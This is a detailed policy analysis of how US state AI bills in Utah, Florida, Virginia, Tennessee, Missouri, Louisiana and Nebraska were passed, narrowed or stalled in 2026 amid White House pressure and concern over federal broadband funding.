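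The supporters' argument works for only part of the bill, because child protection plans for chatbots fit the carve-out well but plans to prevent cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction don't. The carve-out also limits only the federal law that the order proposes, so it never stopped the White House from lobbying against a state bill. Still, the administration could have asked Fiefia to keep the child safety half and drop the rest, as the carve-out suggested, but it ruled out that compromise by calling the whole bill "unfixable."

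### Where HB 286 died

Sources disagree about how far the bill got. *Artificial Intelligence Bills*, a page on the bill tracker Legilist, lists it as having passed the House. KSL first reported that it had passed, then published a correction.

The legislature's record shows that HB 286 died in the House. The log that PRIA reproduces contains no Senate action. BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) lists the bill's final location as the "House file for bills not passed," and the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group that tracks bills, leaves every Senate stage blank.

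On 3 March the House returned the circled bill to its Rules Committee. By the count of days in the session, that was the last day the House could consider its own members' bills, other than appropriations, without a two-thirds vote to suspend the limit. On 6 March, as the session closed, the House struck the bill's enacting clause, the words that would give it legal force. A bill struck this way can't be revived, although a member can introduce an identical one later. The House did the same to another failed AI bill that day, so it was probably disposing of unpassed bills rather than rebuking Fiefia.

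The confusion most likely comes from that other bill, HB 438, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, which was also Fiefia's and did die in the Senate. It would have required companies whose chatbots simulate a personal relationship to remind minors that they weren't talking to a human, stop the chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm, and direct suicidal users to crisis services.

The House passed HB 438 by 68 votes to 1 on 20 February, eight days after the White House memo on HB 286. The Senate rejected it on 5 March by 15 votes to 12, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). Two senators were absent, and the bill fell three votes short of a majority of the 29-member chamber.

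The White House memo did not concern HB 438, and Utah's legislative leaders supported the bill. Schultz had promised that the House would "for sure" move it forward, and Cullimore was its Senate sponsor. PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* (2026) attributed the defeat to concerns over some of the bill's provisions. Three new versions of the bill appeared on the day of the vote. HB 438 is therefore poor evidence that federal pressure stopped Utah from regulating AI. The House vote suggests that many Republicans who left HB 286 on hold were willing to regulate chatbots for children.

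### The AI bills that Utah did pass

Cox signed at least one AI bill, HB 276, on 24 March, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026). This is almost certainly the deepfake bill that Cabrera described in February, which required large technology platforms to get a person's consent before their tools created an intimate image of them. Its sponsor, Republican Representative Ariel Defay, had only one other bill on Legilist's list of AI measures, HB 273, on classroom technology. Legilist records HB 273 as enacted too, but it is a weaker source than the legislature because it was wrong about HB 286.

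Both chambers also passed HB 320, which changes the state's AI policy office and the program in which companies test AI products under its supervision (Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026)). KSL counted four AI-related bills that failed in the same session, including HB 438.

The bills that passed broadly fit the leaders' distinction between using AI and developing it. Utah continued to regulate deepfakes and manage its own AI office, but did not impose safety duties on companies building the most powerful models.

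### Governor Cox's position

KUER reported that Cox, speaking at the Politico event in February while HB 286 was on hold, said "regulation should be left to the states." He also predicted that the Supreme Court would support him if he acted against sexualized chatbots for children.

After the session he sounded closer to the White House. He told PBS Utah that he broadly agreed with the federal government and that "some bills even here" had tried to stifle innovation. He said the White House wanted states to do everything they could on children. He called the failure of HB 438 one of his frustrations and hoped that legislators would try again.

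These positions are compatible if Cox, like Cullimore, wanted Utah to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. Cox didn't name the bills he thought went too far, but HB 286 is an obvious candidate. Of Fiefia's two failed bills, Cox publicly regretted only the loss of HB 438.

### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

DeSantis, who had challenged Trump's plans for an order in December, went much further than Cox in backing a particular bill. SB 482, sponsored by Republican State Senator Tom Leek, carried out the governor's proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights." WLRN's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026) describes its main provisions:

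- Companion chatbots could not talk to minors without a parent's consent.
- Chatbots had to remind users that they were not human.
- Parents could opt their children out of using AI tools at school.
- Elementary schools could give pupils access to AI only with staff supervision, for translation for English learners, or to accommodate a disability.

A company that broke the rules would have had 45 days to fix the problem. If it failed to, or if the attorney general thought the violation too serious to allow that time, it could have faced a fine of $50,000. A company that recklessly let a minor onto its platform without parental consent could have owed that child up to $10,000. The definition of a companion chatbot excluded theme park software, teaching tools and software used mainly by businesses.

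The bill allowed minors to use companion chatbots with a parent's permission, though some news reports described it as a ban. Most of these rules concerned the use of AI, especially by children. They were much closer to Utah's HB 438, and to the kind of law the order's carve-out was supposed to protect, than to HB 286.

DeSantis argued that AI threatened children's safety and personal privacy, and warned of "an age of darkness and deceit." He and his allies connected the bill to a shooting at Florida State University. Attorney General James Uthmeier, a DeSantis appointee, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over claims that its chatbot might have interacted with the suspected gunman, according to the Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom*. In April, DeSantis released a video that compared technology billionaires to the sex offender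 Jeffrey Epstein and asked whose side lawmakers would take.

The Florida Senate passed the bill in early March with support from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026). It passed the bill again on 28 April, the first day of a special session, with one senator opposed.

That senator, Republican Erin Grall, cast the only vote against the bill that day. She thought it was too weak, objected to its opt-out provision and its lack of a right for individuals to sue, and said it "weakens protections for parents and for consumers" (WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis' AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026)).

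### Why Speaker Perez refused

House Speaker Daniel Perez stopped the bill both times. In the week the Senate first passed it, he told reporters that he would not bring it up and that he agreed with the White House on state AI laws, Axios reported. DeSantis then called the special session, mainly to redraw Florida's congressional districts, and added AI and vaccines to the agenda. Within minutes of opening the House on 28 April, Perez announced that it would deal only with the districts.

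He gave members the procedural reason that nobody had filed House bills on the other two subjects before the session began. This explains very little, because the House also did not take up an AI bill that the Senate passed during the regular session. By April, House members knew that their Speaker opposed the proposal, so his opposition more likely caused the lack of a House bill than resulted from it.

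Perez mainly argued that Washington should act first. "This is bigger than just one state," he told reporters after the announcement, and he hoped the federal government would "take the lead." If it didn't, he said, Florida would have to act, and he indicated that the next Speaker, Sam Garrison, would take up the issue.

Perez had made a similar case on television before the special session, saying that nothing in the order or in proposed federal legislation gave states a "mandate" to write 50 different sets of AI rules. States don't need a mandate to legislate, but Perez preferred a national standard in both March and April.

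His feud with DeSantis is another possible explanation. For years the House had given the governor almost everything he wanted, until Perez became Speaker in November 2024 and began to assert its independence. Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* traced the decline in DeSantis's power to his defeat by Trump in the 2024 presidential primaries. Because DeSantis had run against Trump, Florida Republicans could oppose him without seeming disloyal to Trump. On AI, Perez could even defy DeSantis by agreeing with the president.

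Perez also refused to consider the special session's vaccine bill, on the same day and for the same procedural reason as the AI bill, although Trump's AI order had nothing to do with vaccines. He also said he was "uncomfortable" with loosening school vaccination rules that had worked for decades. So the House was willing to reject one of DeSantis's priorities even when the AI order was not a factor.

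The House did, however, take up the congressional map even though DeSantis's office had drafted it, which a feud alone would not predict. Axios noted that both Trump and Perez supported the map. It was also designed to create four more Republican-leaning seats, which gave House Republicans their own reason to want it.

Perez probably decided against the AI bill for both reasons. The House was already resisting DeSantis, so it might well have blocked the bill even if Trump had never signed the order. But the order let Perez present his refusal as a principled position on federal policy and made the refusal safer within his party.

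WLRN, republishing a Florida Phoenix article, reported that the White House had contacted Perez to discourage the bill. The article doesn't identify who contacted him or when, leaving it unclear whether the administration changed his mind or he already agreed.

WLRN also reported that a leading pro-AI political committee had given $5 million to Byron Donalds, the Republican congressman favored to succeed DeSantis. Donalds had no vote on the bill, so the donation is better evidence that the industry is interested in Florida's next governor than that it influenced Perez.

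### The leaders who control the calendar

Republicans sponsored the Utah and Florida bills, and other Republicans voted for them whenever they had a recorded vote. The decisive opposition came from a few Republican leaders with power over the agenda. That power was more direct in Florida, where Perez could announce that his chamber would not consider a bill. In Utah, the majority leader needed the House's agreement to put HB 286 on hold.

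Stopping the bills without a floor vote in either House suits legislators under pressure from both the president and their voters, because no member had to cast a recorded vote against protecting children from chatbots. It also makes support hard to measure. The 8-0 committee vote in Utah suggests some support for HB 286, but passage would have required 38 votes in the 75-member House, and no one outside the chamber can tell how close Fiefia was. In Florida, the Senate's votes show broad support among Republican senators but don't show how House Republicans would have voted.

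Because Republican leaders could stop the bills, the White House did not have to persuade every Republican legislator, many of whom might have found a one-sentence memo unconvincing. In Utah, it contacted the bill's sponsor and the Senate majority leader, and in Florida, it reportedly contacted the Speaker.

In early March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" by officials' efforts to make legislators in Utah and elsewhere abandon AI safety bills. They argued that state action was consistent with conservative principles and with Trump's goals, according to Axios. Supporters of HB 286 also put up billboards in Utah attacking Sacks.

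One of the letter's signers, Ohio Representative Thad Claggett, was rewriting a bill that would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood. He told Axios that he would keep working on it and ask for the White House's views once it was ready. His answer suggests that even Republicans who resented the pressure expected to consult the administration before passing a bill.

Party loyalty does not fully explain what happened to HB 286. In 2025, Utah's House Republican leaders joined a letter opposing the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, as FOX 13 News reported in *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. They were willing to oppose Trump to protect the state's general power to regulate AI, but a year later they gave way on a bill that some of them already had doubts about.

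Schultz and Perez also didn't mention the order's threat to broadband money in the remarks that reporters quoted. Schultz spoke of national security and Perez of federal leadership. They may have had the money in mind, but a legislator could easily have defended dropping a bill by pointing to the risk of losing federal funds.

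## Virginia: a Democratic majority postpones AI bills, January to March 2026

Delegate Cliff Hayes, a Chesapeake Democrat, did the most to hold back AI bills in Virginia, and he openly gave the broadband money as a reason. Between early February and early March 2026, the House Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee, which he chairs, killed or postponed bills on chatbots, therapy and health insurance. The Senate had passed two of these bills with only one dissenting vote in total.

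Democrats had seemed likely to pass more AI laws in 2026. In March 2025 Republican Governor Glenn Youngkin had vetoed HB 2094, a bill modeled on Colorado's AI law, according to the legal reference site Ungovr. Abigail Spanberger's election as governor removed the threat of another Republican veto.

The Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), the legislature's research body on technology, had also been preparing bills. Hayes chaired the 12-legislator panel. In October 2025 it backed a bill on labeling AI-generated content. In November, five weeks before Trump signed the order, it endorsed seven recommendations for legislation on AI in health care, according to its annual report, JCOTS (2025).

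### Hayes's three tests

Hayes told colleagues that an AI bill had to meet three conditions, as the Virginia news site Cardinal News (2026) reported:

- It could not conflict with the Consumer Data Protection Act, the state's privacy law.
- If it cost taxpayers money, the state budget had to provide for it.
- It could not endanger Virginia's money from BEAD, the federal broadband program.

Committees routinely ask whether a bill fits existing law and what it costs, but the third test was new. It was also hard to apply, because Hayes had to guess what the administration would object to. The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws was not due until 11 March, three days before the session ended.

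Hayes described the review of each bill's risk to BEAD as a group effort that included Spanberger's office, according to WMRA's *Trump order looms as Virginia legislators consider regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Her spokesperson confirmed that the office was working with the bills' sponsors, partly to account for federal actions, "particularly those that risk federal broadband infrastructure funding" (VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026)).

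The same statement mentioned Spanberger's goal of making Virginia the best state for business, so broadband was not her only concern. It did not say she had asked anyone to stop a particular bill. Hayes said the vetting had begun before she took office, which suggests the legislature started it and the governor went along.

The group read the order broadly. It flagged one of Hayes's own bills, which would have limited the use of AI bots to buy up concert tickets, though such bots have little to do with Trump's complaints in the order about biased models and burdens on AI developers. Hayes withdrew the bill.

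### What happened to the bills

A Virginia committee can table a bill, which normally kills it, or "continue" it to next year's session, which keeps it formally alive. The outcomes below come from Cardinal News and two Virginia House of Delegates records, *Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026) and *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026).

| Bill | Subject | Senate vote | Outcome in the House |
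|---|---|---|---|
| HB 635 | Companion chatbots | None | Continued to 2027 on 9 February |
| SB 586 | Health insurers' use of AI | 23-16 | Continued to 2027 on 23 February |
| SB 796 | Chatbots | 39-1 | Continued to 2027 on 2 March |
| SB 269 | AI in therapy | 39-0 | Continued to 2027 on 2 March |
| SB 85 | Users' control of their data | 40-0 | Tabled in committee |

Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat and former technology lawyer, introduced HB 635. It would have banned companion chatbots for minors if the chatbots could, for example, encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit conversations. BillTrack50 (2026) lists Hayes, who postponed the bill, as one of its sponsors.

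Maldonado blamed the order's "chilling effect." She had thought her bill was probably safe because the order made an exception for child safety, but she later pointed to the White House's warning to Utah. That warning came three days after the committee postponed HB 635, so it can't have caused the decision, though it made the committee's caution look more reasonable.

The child safety argument covered only part of her bill. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026) shows that many of the bill's rules applied to users of all ages. Companies would have had to remind users every 30 minutes that they were talking to a machine, and to publish their safety test findings. The Commerce Department might have flagged the publication requirement as a possible First Amendment problem.

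SB 796, by Republican Senator Tara Durant, fit the exception even less well. Its title mentioned minors, but JCOTS found no rules specific to them in the version that the House committee continued. The bill covered general-purpose chatbots as well as companion chatbots, if the operator had at least 500,000 monthly users. Operators would have had to report deaths, suicide attempts and severe injuries linked to their chatbots to the attorney general within 15 days. They would have faced penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, and people harmed could have sued.

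Durant said the death of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot inspired the bill. "Can these children wait another day?" she asked after the House postponed it, according to Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026).

The committee postponed SB 269 at the same meeting. The bill would have let therapists use AI only if they took full responsibility for it and told their patients. A subcommittee had already voted 6 to 4 to table a House bill on the same subject.

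The connection to broadband money is clearest for SB 586, by Democratic Senator Saddam Salim. The bill would have required health insurers to disclose how they used AI to manage claims and barred them from denying a claim based on AI alone. At the 23 February hearing, Hayes named it among the bills to postpone because they might affect the federal funds.

The outcome of SB 85 is harder to explain. The bill would have given users of social media and AI services more control over the content they created and their online connections. Because it dealt with the same subject as the state's privacy law, it may have failed Hayes's first test rather than his third.

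Cost may have stopped another bill, on AI systems that impersonate licensed professionals. Hayes's committee approved it on 9 February, but two days later an Appropriations subcommittee tabled it 5-0, according to the Virginia House of Delegates.

Legilist lists eight AI-related measures that passed and at least 17 bills that did not. The count of 17 overstates the order's effect because it includes bills on rents and warehouse work, and because many bills fail every year. The legislators' own explanations are better evidence, and VPM News reported that those whose AI bills failed mainly cited the order and the threat to broadband funding.

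Kira Allmann, JCOTS's chief policy analyst, went further in a September interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*. She described a "dramatic chilling effect" and thought probably all of the session's AI bills had failed because of concerns about federal policy. Several did pass, but Allmann's job was to study the failed chatbot bills for the legislature, and her account supports what Hayes and Maldonado had said at the time.

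### How much broadband money was at risk

Hayes gave reporters and colleagues three very different figures for the money at stake. NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal Virginia Overview* (2025) puts the state's total allocation at $1,481,489,573 and the cost of its planned internet connections at $545,170,411. The order threatens only the remaining $936,319,162 in non-deployment funds.

- **$1.48 billion** is the whole allocation. Hayes used this figure after the session, when he told Radio IQ that it was "at stake." More than a third of it was for building connections.
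- **Over $800 million** is roughly the leftover money. Hayes used this figure at the hearing on 23 February. It is lower than NTIA's number, probably because he relied on an earlier state estimate. In November 2025 Cardinal News reported that Virginia expected to spend $613 million on connections, which would leave about $868 million.
- **$300 million** is the amount that Hayes told Radio IQ was "out there on the hook," in the interview that WMRA carried in February. He didn't say what it measured, and it doesn't match either part of the allocation.

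The second figure is therefore the best estimate of how much money the order could affect. But Virginia, like other states, did not yet know whether it could spend that money at all. State officials hoped to use it to fill gaps in cellphone coverage and bring broadband to apartment buildings.

Federal officials were already describing the same money as savings. NTIA's overview lists the $936 million under "Cost Savings," and NTIA head Arielle Roth, quoted in the state's announcement that its plan had been approved, praised Virginia for "nearly a billion dollars in savings" (Virginia DHCD's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces Federal Approval of Virginia’s BEAD Final Proposal*).

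### Salim's "smoke screen"

Just after the committee postponed his insurance bill, Salim sounded sympathetic. He told VPM News that "concerns are real" and blamed the federal government for not wanting states to do anything. After the session he was more critical, telling Cardinal News that legislators were moving too slowly out of caution and using the order as a "smoke screen."

Salim argued that the administration was already cutting Virginia's funding whatever the state did. He didn't believe his bills would have affected the BEAD money, and said the state could have sued if they had. Another Democrat, Senator Stella Pekarsky, also lost an AI bill over the broadband concerns. She said she understood them but didn't think the legislature could "legislate from a position of fear."

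Federal officials' descriptions of the leftover funds support Salim's first point. The prospect of a lawsuit is less reassuring. US Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who helped draft the BEAD law, called the threat a "gross overreach of federal power," but the law's limits on court challenges would still have applied.

Even a small risk to such a large sum can justify waiting. If passing the bills would have lowered Virginia's chance of getting the leftover money by ten percentage points, the expected loss would have been about $94 million, which a legislator could reasonably weigh against a year's delay. But if the chance was already close to zero, passing the bills could hardly have lowered it, and Virginia gained very little by postponing them.

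Hayes also had objections unrelated to Trump. He told VPM News that many of the bills were premature and not "sound structurally in terms of technology." He thought Virginia could learn from other states' laws, and said being a leader in technology "doesn't mean you have to be first." These remarks partly support Salim, because they suggest that Hayes might have postponed some of the bills even without the order.

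But the order was more than an excuse, since Hayes withdrew one of his own bills because of it, weakened another and postponed a third. It most likely gave Hayes, a cautious chairman, a strong reason to wait, even on bills he wanted to pass.

Some Republicans were less worried than he was. Senator Bill Stanley, who voted for Durant's chatbot bill, dismissed the threat of funding cuts. "We don't have to follow what Washington does all the time," he said, according to WMRA. Stanley could say this more easily because Democrats controlled the legislature and would have taken much of the blame if the state lost the money.

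Party may still have affected what Democrats did. Maldonado said the House was weighing "the potential targeting of Virginia." Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin had predicted to Roll Call that the administration would be more likely to punish Democratic-led states. If he was right, Virginia's Democrats had more reason than Republicans to be careful.

### What Virginia did pass

Virginia's legislature still approved several AI measures, most of them unanimously or nearly so:

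- HB 797 and SB 384 ordered a study of independent organizations that would check the safety of AI systems.
- HB 1186 and SB 394 directed the state to develop guidance on AI in schools.
- HB 580 expanded the work of the state's consumer lawyers to cover AI fraud and abuse.
- HJ 32 ordered a study of AI policies at public colleges and universities, along with a model policy.

These measures mostly concern research and the state's own institutions, and the order exempts state governments' use of AI. None of them sets safety rules for companies that build or sell AI. Delegate Sam Rasoul, the Democrat who sponsored HB 1186, wanted a stronger mandate for schools but told Radio IQ that the goal was "not to encroach on the EO."

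Hayes's own bill, HB 797, passed in a much reduced form. Under the original text, the state would have licensed the independent organizations and set up an AI safety advisory board. On 24 February a Senate committee considered a replacement text that only ordered a study (Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026)). Hayes told Radio IQ that he had made the change because the order threatened broadband money.

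Cardinal News' end-of-session summary still described the licensing plan, but the law in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires only the study, which JCOTS had to finish by 1 November. The law places no duties on any AI company, but Fathom (2026), a group that promotes independent verification, called it "landmark" legislation when announcing on 13 April that Spanberger had signed it.

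The legislature was much more willing to regulate data centers, which house the computers AI runs on. It sent Spanberger bills requiring cleaner backup generators, noise assessments for large new sites near homes and schools, and public reports on water use. The generator bill passed the House 61 to 34, so Democrats were willing to act despite substantial opposition. Data center infrastructure is also one of the order's exceptions.

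The two chatbot bills went to JCOTS for study. In August its staff recommended introducing chatbot legislation again, noting that 16 states had enacted such laws that year despite the order. Hayes had already promised new proposals for 2027 on young people's use of chatbots.

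## White House calls to Tennessee, Nebraska, Missouri and Louisiana, March to May 2026

After its memo to Utah, the White House relied mostly on conversations with state officials, many of them by phone. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in PYMNTS's *White House Pressures GOP-led States to Back Off AI Regulations* (2026), by late April 2026 it had lobbied lawmakers and governors in at least six Republican-controlled states: Utah, Florida, Tennessee, Missouri, Louisiana and Nebraska. The evidence of this lobbying is strongest for Tennessee, where the bill's sponsor described the White House call at a public hearing, and weakest for Nebraska, where it comes mainly from anonymous sources.

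### Tennessee: a sponsor cuts his own bill

SB 2171, by Republican State Senator Ken Yager, resembled Utah's HB 286. It covered developers of frontier models and companies whose chatbots minors were likely to use. On 24 March, Yager told a Senate committee that the bill was "dear to my heart" because it protected children, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*.

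On 7 April, Yager told another committee that the White House had called that morning. "This bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House," he said, as Axios' *Scoop* reported. The amendment removed the duties on frontier developers. NetChoice, a technology trade group that objected to those duties, had said they included public safety plans, risk disclosures before a model's release and quarterly reports to the state attorney general. Yager now stressed that the bill regulated "only chatbots."

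The rest of the bill was still fairly demanding. It would have applied to chatbots with more than a million users and at least $25 million in revenue, according to Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings, in its summary of the hearing. Operators would have had to publish child safety plans, assess the risks to children before deploying new models and report critical incidents within 15 days.

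A second named source supports Yager's account. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that backed a similar bill in Nebraska, told a Tennessee advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the new text reflected its feedback (StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026)).

Despite the cuts, the Senate sent Yager's bill back to committee on 15 April. The House passed its own version 94 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), but the Senate never held a final vote on it. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the Senate bill as dead on 24 April.

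It is unclear why the Senate stopped a bill that its sponsor had already narrowed to suit the White House. Senators may have had their own doubts about regulating chatbots. On 14 April they had rewritten another chatbot bill, which would have let users and parents sue, so that it only ordered a study, according to Legilist's *SB 1700* (2026). The rewritten bill became law in May.

Tennessee did enact some narrower rules. LexBlog (2026) reports that on 1 April Governor Bill Lee signed a ban on advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional, which people can enforce through private lawsuits. He also signed a law excluding AI from legal personhood, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026).

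### Missouri: a liability bill and $900 million

Missouri's SB 1012, by Republican State Senator Joe Nicola, was about the liability and legal status of AI systems, not frontier models. It said that a person or an organization, never the AI system itself, is liable for harm the system causes, and left courts to decide who was responsible in each case. It also barred AI systems from owning property, serving as corporate officers or marrying people. Republican Senator Brad Hudson added age checks for chatbots and a ban on those likely to encourage minors to harm themselves or engage in sexual conduct.

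The Senate debate soon turned to broadband. Missouri had been allotted $1.7 billion in BEAD money and had approval to spend $814 million of it on internet connections, which left about $900 million at risk, according to Missouri Independent's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026). Republican Senator Jamie Burger read Trump's entire order aloud and asked Nicola to respond, and Nicola said that "an executive order is not law." Nicola later told the outlet that uncertainty over the money was the main source of opposition to his bill.

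Burger also doubted that a state law could work when people could cross into Illinois or Arkansas. Republican Representative Louis Riggs made the financial argument more bluntly, saying that AI restrictions would "literally cost us $900 million." Riggs was too certain, because Missouri didn't yet know whether it could keep the money. US Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, had proposed returning all the states' BEAD savings to the Treasury, and Riggs himself was sponsoring a resolution that urged Washington to let Missouri keep its share.

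Nicola then contacted the White House. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), an article for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, reports that the White House called lawmakers in Missouri, but Nicola says in the same article that he placed the call. He said he spoke to Alex Meyer, the director of intergovernmental affairs, who found the bill too broad, thought some penalties "a bit steep" and worried about strict limits on developers. This evidence is unusually specific because Nicola named the official and described his objections, but it is only Nicola's side of the conversation. Nothing in it suggests that Meyer had prompted the senators who raised the broadband money.

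Nicola disagreed with Meyer but began an eleventh version of the bill, saying he was "willing to soften it for the developers." He said the White House had promised him a conference call with its AI policy staff, but a week later the call had not happened.

The Senate passed the bill 20–10 on 6 May. A House committee killed it six days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence* (2026). The Columbia Missourian reported that the committee's vote was unanimous.

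By then the bill also covered political advertising and required companion chatbot operators to report users' crises to the state's mental health department. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, told the committee that the bill was too broad, and the Missouri Chamber of Commerce complained of drafting errors. The Columbia Missourian's account of the hearing doesn't mention broadband. The threat to broadband funding clearly slowed the bill in the Senate, but the House committee may have rejected it for other reasons.

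### Louisiana: seven bills shelved

Louisiana legislators filed nearly 20 AI bills for the session that began in March. By the end of the month, six of them had confirmed that they were shelving seven bills in total, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). The shelved bills included measures to:

- limit AI in health insurance decisions and medical treatment;
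- make employers disclose when they used AI in employment decisions;
- stop AI from recreating people's identities or artistic work without permission;
- limit how chatbots could interact with children.

Republican Representative Vincent Cox withdrew two bills after Governor Jeff Landry's office asked him to. Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) quotes him as saying, "As much as I like my bills, our rural parishes need broadband." Democratic Senator Jay Luneau gave the same reason for dropping his health insurance bill.

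Luneau's decision resembles that of Cliff Hayes, the Virginia Democrat who postponed AI bills to protect the same kind of funding. Earlier, in June 2025, California Assemblywoman Tasha Boerner, a Democrat, withdrew a bill requiring $15 broadband plans because she feared it would cost the state $1.86 billion in BEAD money. The risk of losing broadband funds could therefore influence Democrats as well as Republicans.

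Louisiana Senate President Cameron Henry, a Republican, said he had spoken to the White House twice about AI legislation. He also gave officials a list of House and Senate bills to review, the radio station ALT 92.3 reported. According to PYMNTS, he agreed to pause state action at the administration's request but warned, "We can't sit around and wait forever."

Henry did not say which bills the White House opposed. Cox heard of the administration's objections through Landry, whose spokesperson wouldn't say whether the governor had asked legislators to withdraw bills. Landry may also have had his own reasons. The Pelican Institute, a conservative think tank that works closely with him, was publicly urging legislators to drop AI regulation, arguing that it would slow progress and help China.

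Five lawmakers were still pursuing at least six AI bills, including one to restrict mental health chatbots. But only three AI bills had reached a floor vote by the end of March. All three dealt with sexual images of minors, and each passed its first chamber unanimously.

### Nebraska: chatbot rules survive

Nebraska's LB 1083, by Republican State Senator Tanya Storer, also covered both frontier developers and large chatbot providers. At a hearing on 9 February, Storer said it complied with Trump's order because states could still protect minors. The state attorney general's office supported the bill and nobody testified against it, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*.

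On 24 March the committee advanced the bill with an amendment that replaced its entire text with a strict chatbot bill by Senator Dave Murman. That version failed too. The chatbot rules that became law came from a third bill, by Democratic Senator Eliot Bostar, which the legislature added to a farm data bill. The comparison below uses the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026) and the final law, *Legislative Bill 525* (2026).

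| | Storer's original bill | Murman's replacement | Bostar's rules, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Large frontier developers and chatbot providers | Platforms with human-like chatbots | Operators of public conversational AI services |
| Main duties | Publish safety plans and risk assessments; report incidents | Put users' interests before profit; keep minors away from human-like features | Tell minors they are talking to AI; limit sexual content for them; refer suicidal users to help |
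| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation for developers and $50,000 for chatbot providers | Up to $10,000 per violation | At least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Only by whistleblowers | By users and parents | None |

The legislature passed Bostar's rules 49 to 0 on 10 April as part of the farm data bill, and Governor Jim Pillen, a Republican, signed them four days later. The rules take effect in July 2027. LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) shows that Storer's bill died on 17 April.

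Anonymous sources told Axios that White House officials had pressed Nebraska lawmakers for changes. Axios didn't date the conversations, so they may have come before or after the committee replaced Storer's text. The Wall Street Journal reported that after talks with the White House, Pillen's staff signaled that broadband money mattered more than AI regulation. Storer said publicly that she was "disappointed that states are being told to wait." Her remark is consistent with these reports, but in it she didn't say who was telling states to wait.

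Industry support also helps explain which rules survived. Google, the Greater Omaha Chamber and the trade association Tech Nebraska testified for Bostar's bill, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *LB1185* (2026). Tech Nebraska liked that the bill neither let individuals sue nor made developers automatically liable for other companies' use of their models. Murman's bill would have let individuals sue, so companies had good reason to prefer Bostar's regardless of what the White House thought.

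Storer still pursued the issue of frontier models through the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Resolution 421*, in which she and eight colleagues proposed a study of AI's risks to public safety and what Nebraska should do about them.

### Did the White House spare child safety bills?

MultiState concluded that the administration was blocking California-style rules for frontier models while letting states protect children from chatbots. The White House had made a similar distinction in its 20 March recommendations for a federal AI law. In a passage quoted by NetChoice, it called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, partly for national security reasons. It also said states should remain free to protect children.

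Tennessee fits this description best, because the White House asked Yager to remove the frontier provisions and he kept the child safety ones. Nebraska's results fit too, and Idaho, another Republican-led state, also enacted chatbot rules that spring, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). In Missouri, Meyer reportedly objected to penalties and limits on developers, and Nicola mentioned no complaint about the chatbot rules for minors.

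But child safety rules often failed along with the rest. Missouri's failed with the liability bill, and Tennessee's failed even after Yager had removed what the White House disliked. Louisiana doesn't fit the pattern well, since the shelved bills that reporters described dealt with uses of AI, and one would have protected children from chatbots. The White House may never have objected to that bill. With hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, legislators who don't know which bills the administration would oppose will probably drop some that it would have tolerated.

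The administration's approach may also have changed. In February it rejected all of Utah's bill, including the child protection plans, and reportedly lobbied Florida's Speaker against a bill with many protections for minors. Yager's call came after the March recommendations had clarified the administration's position, and this time the White House suggested cuts instead of calling the bill "unfixable."

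White House officials denied opposing safeguards. One told The Daily Signal that the administration wanted a national framework that would "protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property, and safeguard communities." Another described the outreach as routine coordination, according to PYMNTS.

A legislator who agreed to wait for Congress was giving up a state safeguard for a federal one that might never come. A single national standard could protect children in every state and spare companies conflicting rules, but Congress had not passed one. The calls also risked making a federal law harder to pass. A source involved in the Tennessee bill told Mitchell that the calls had "sabotaged a lot of negotiation" by antagonizing Senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri, two Republicans whose support the administration needed.

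### Republicans who objected

The Republican state lawmakers' letter to Trump about the pressure on Utah was dated 3 March, five weeks before Yager's call. The text published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) has 51 signatures from 22 states. The lawmakers urged the White House to "discontinue efforts to block state AI laws," including those from Republican legislatures, and to treat state lawmakers as partners in writing a national framework. They also praised Trump's AI policy and offered to help make state rules more consistent.

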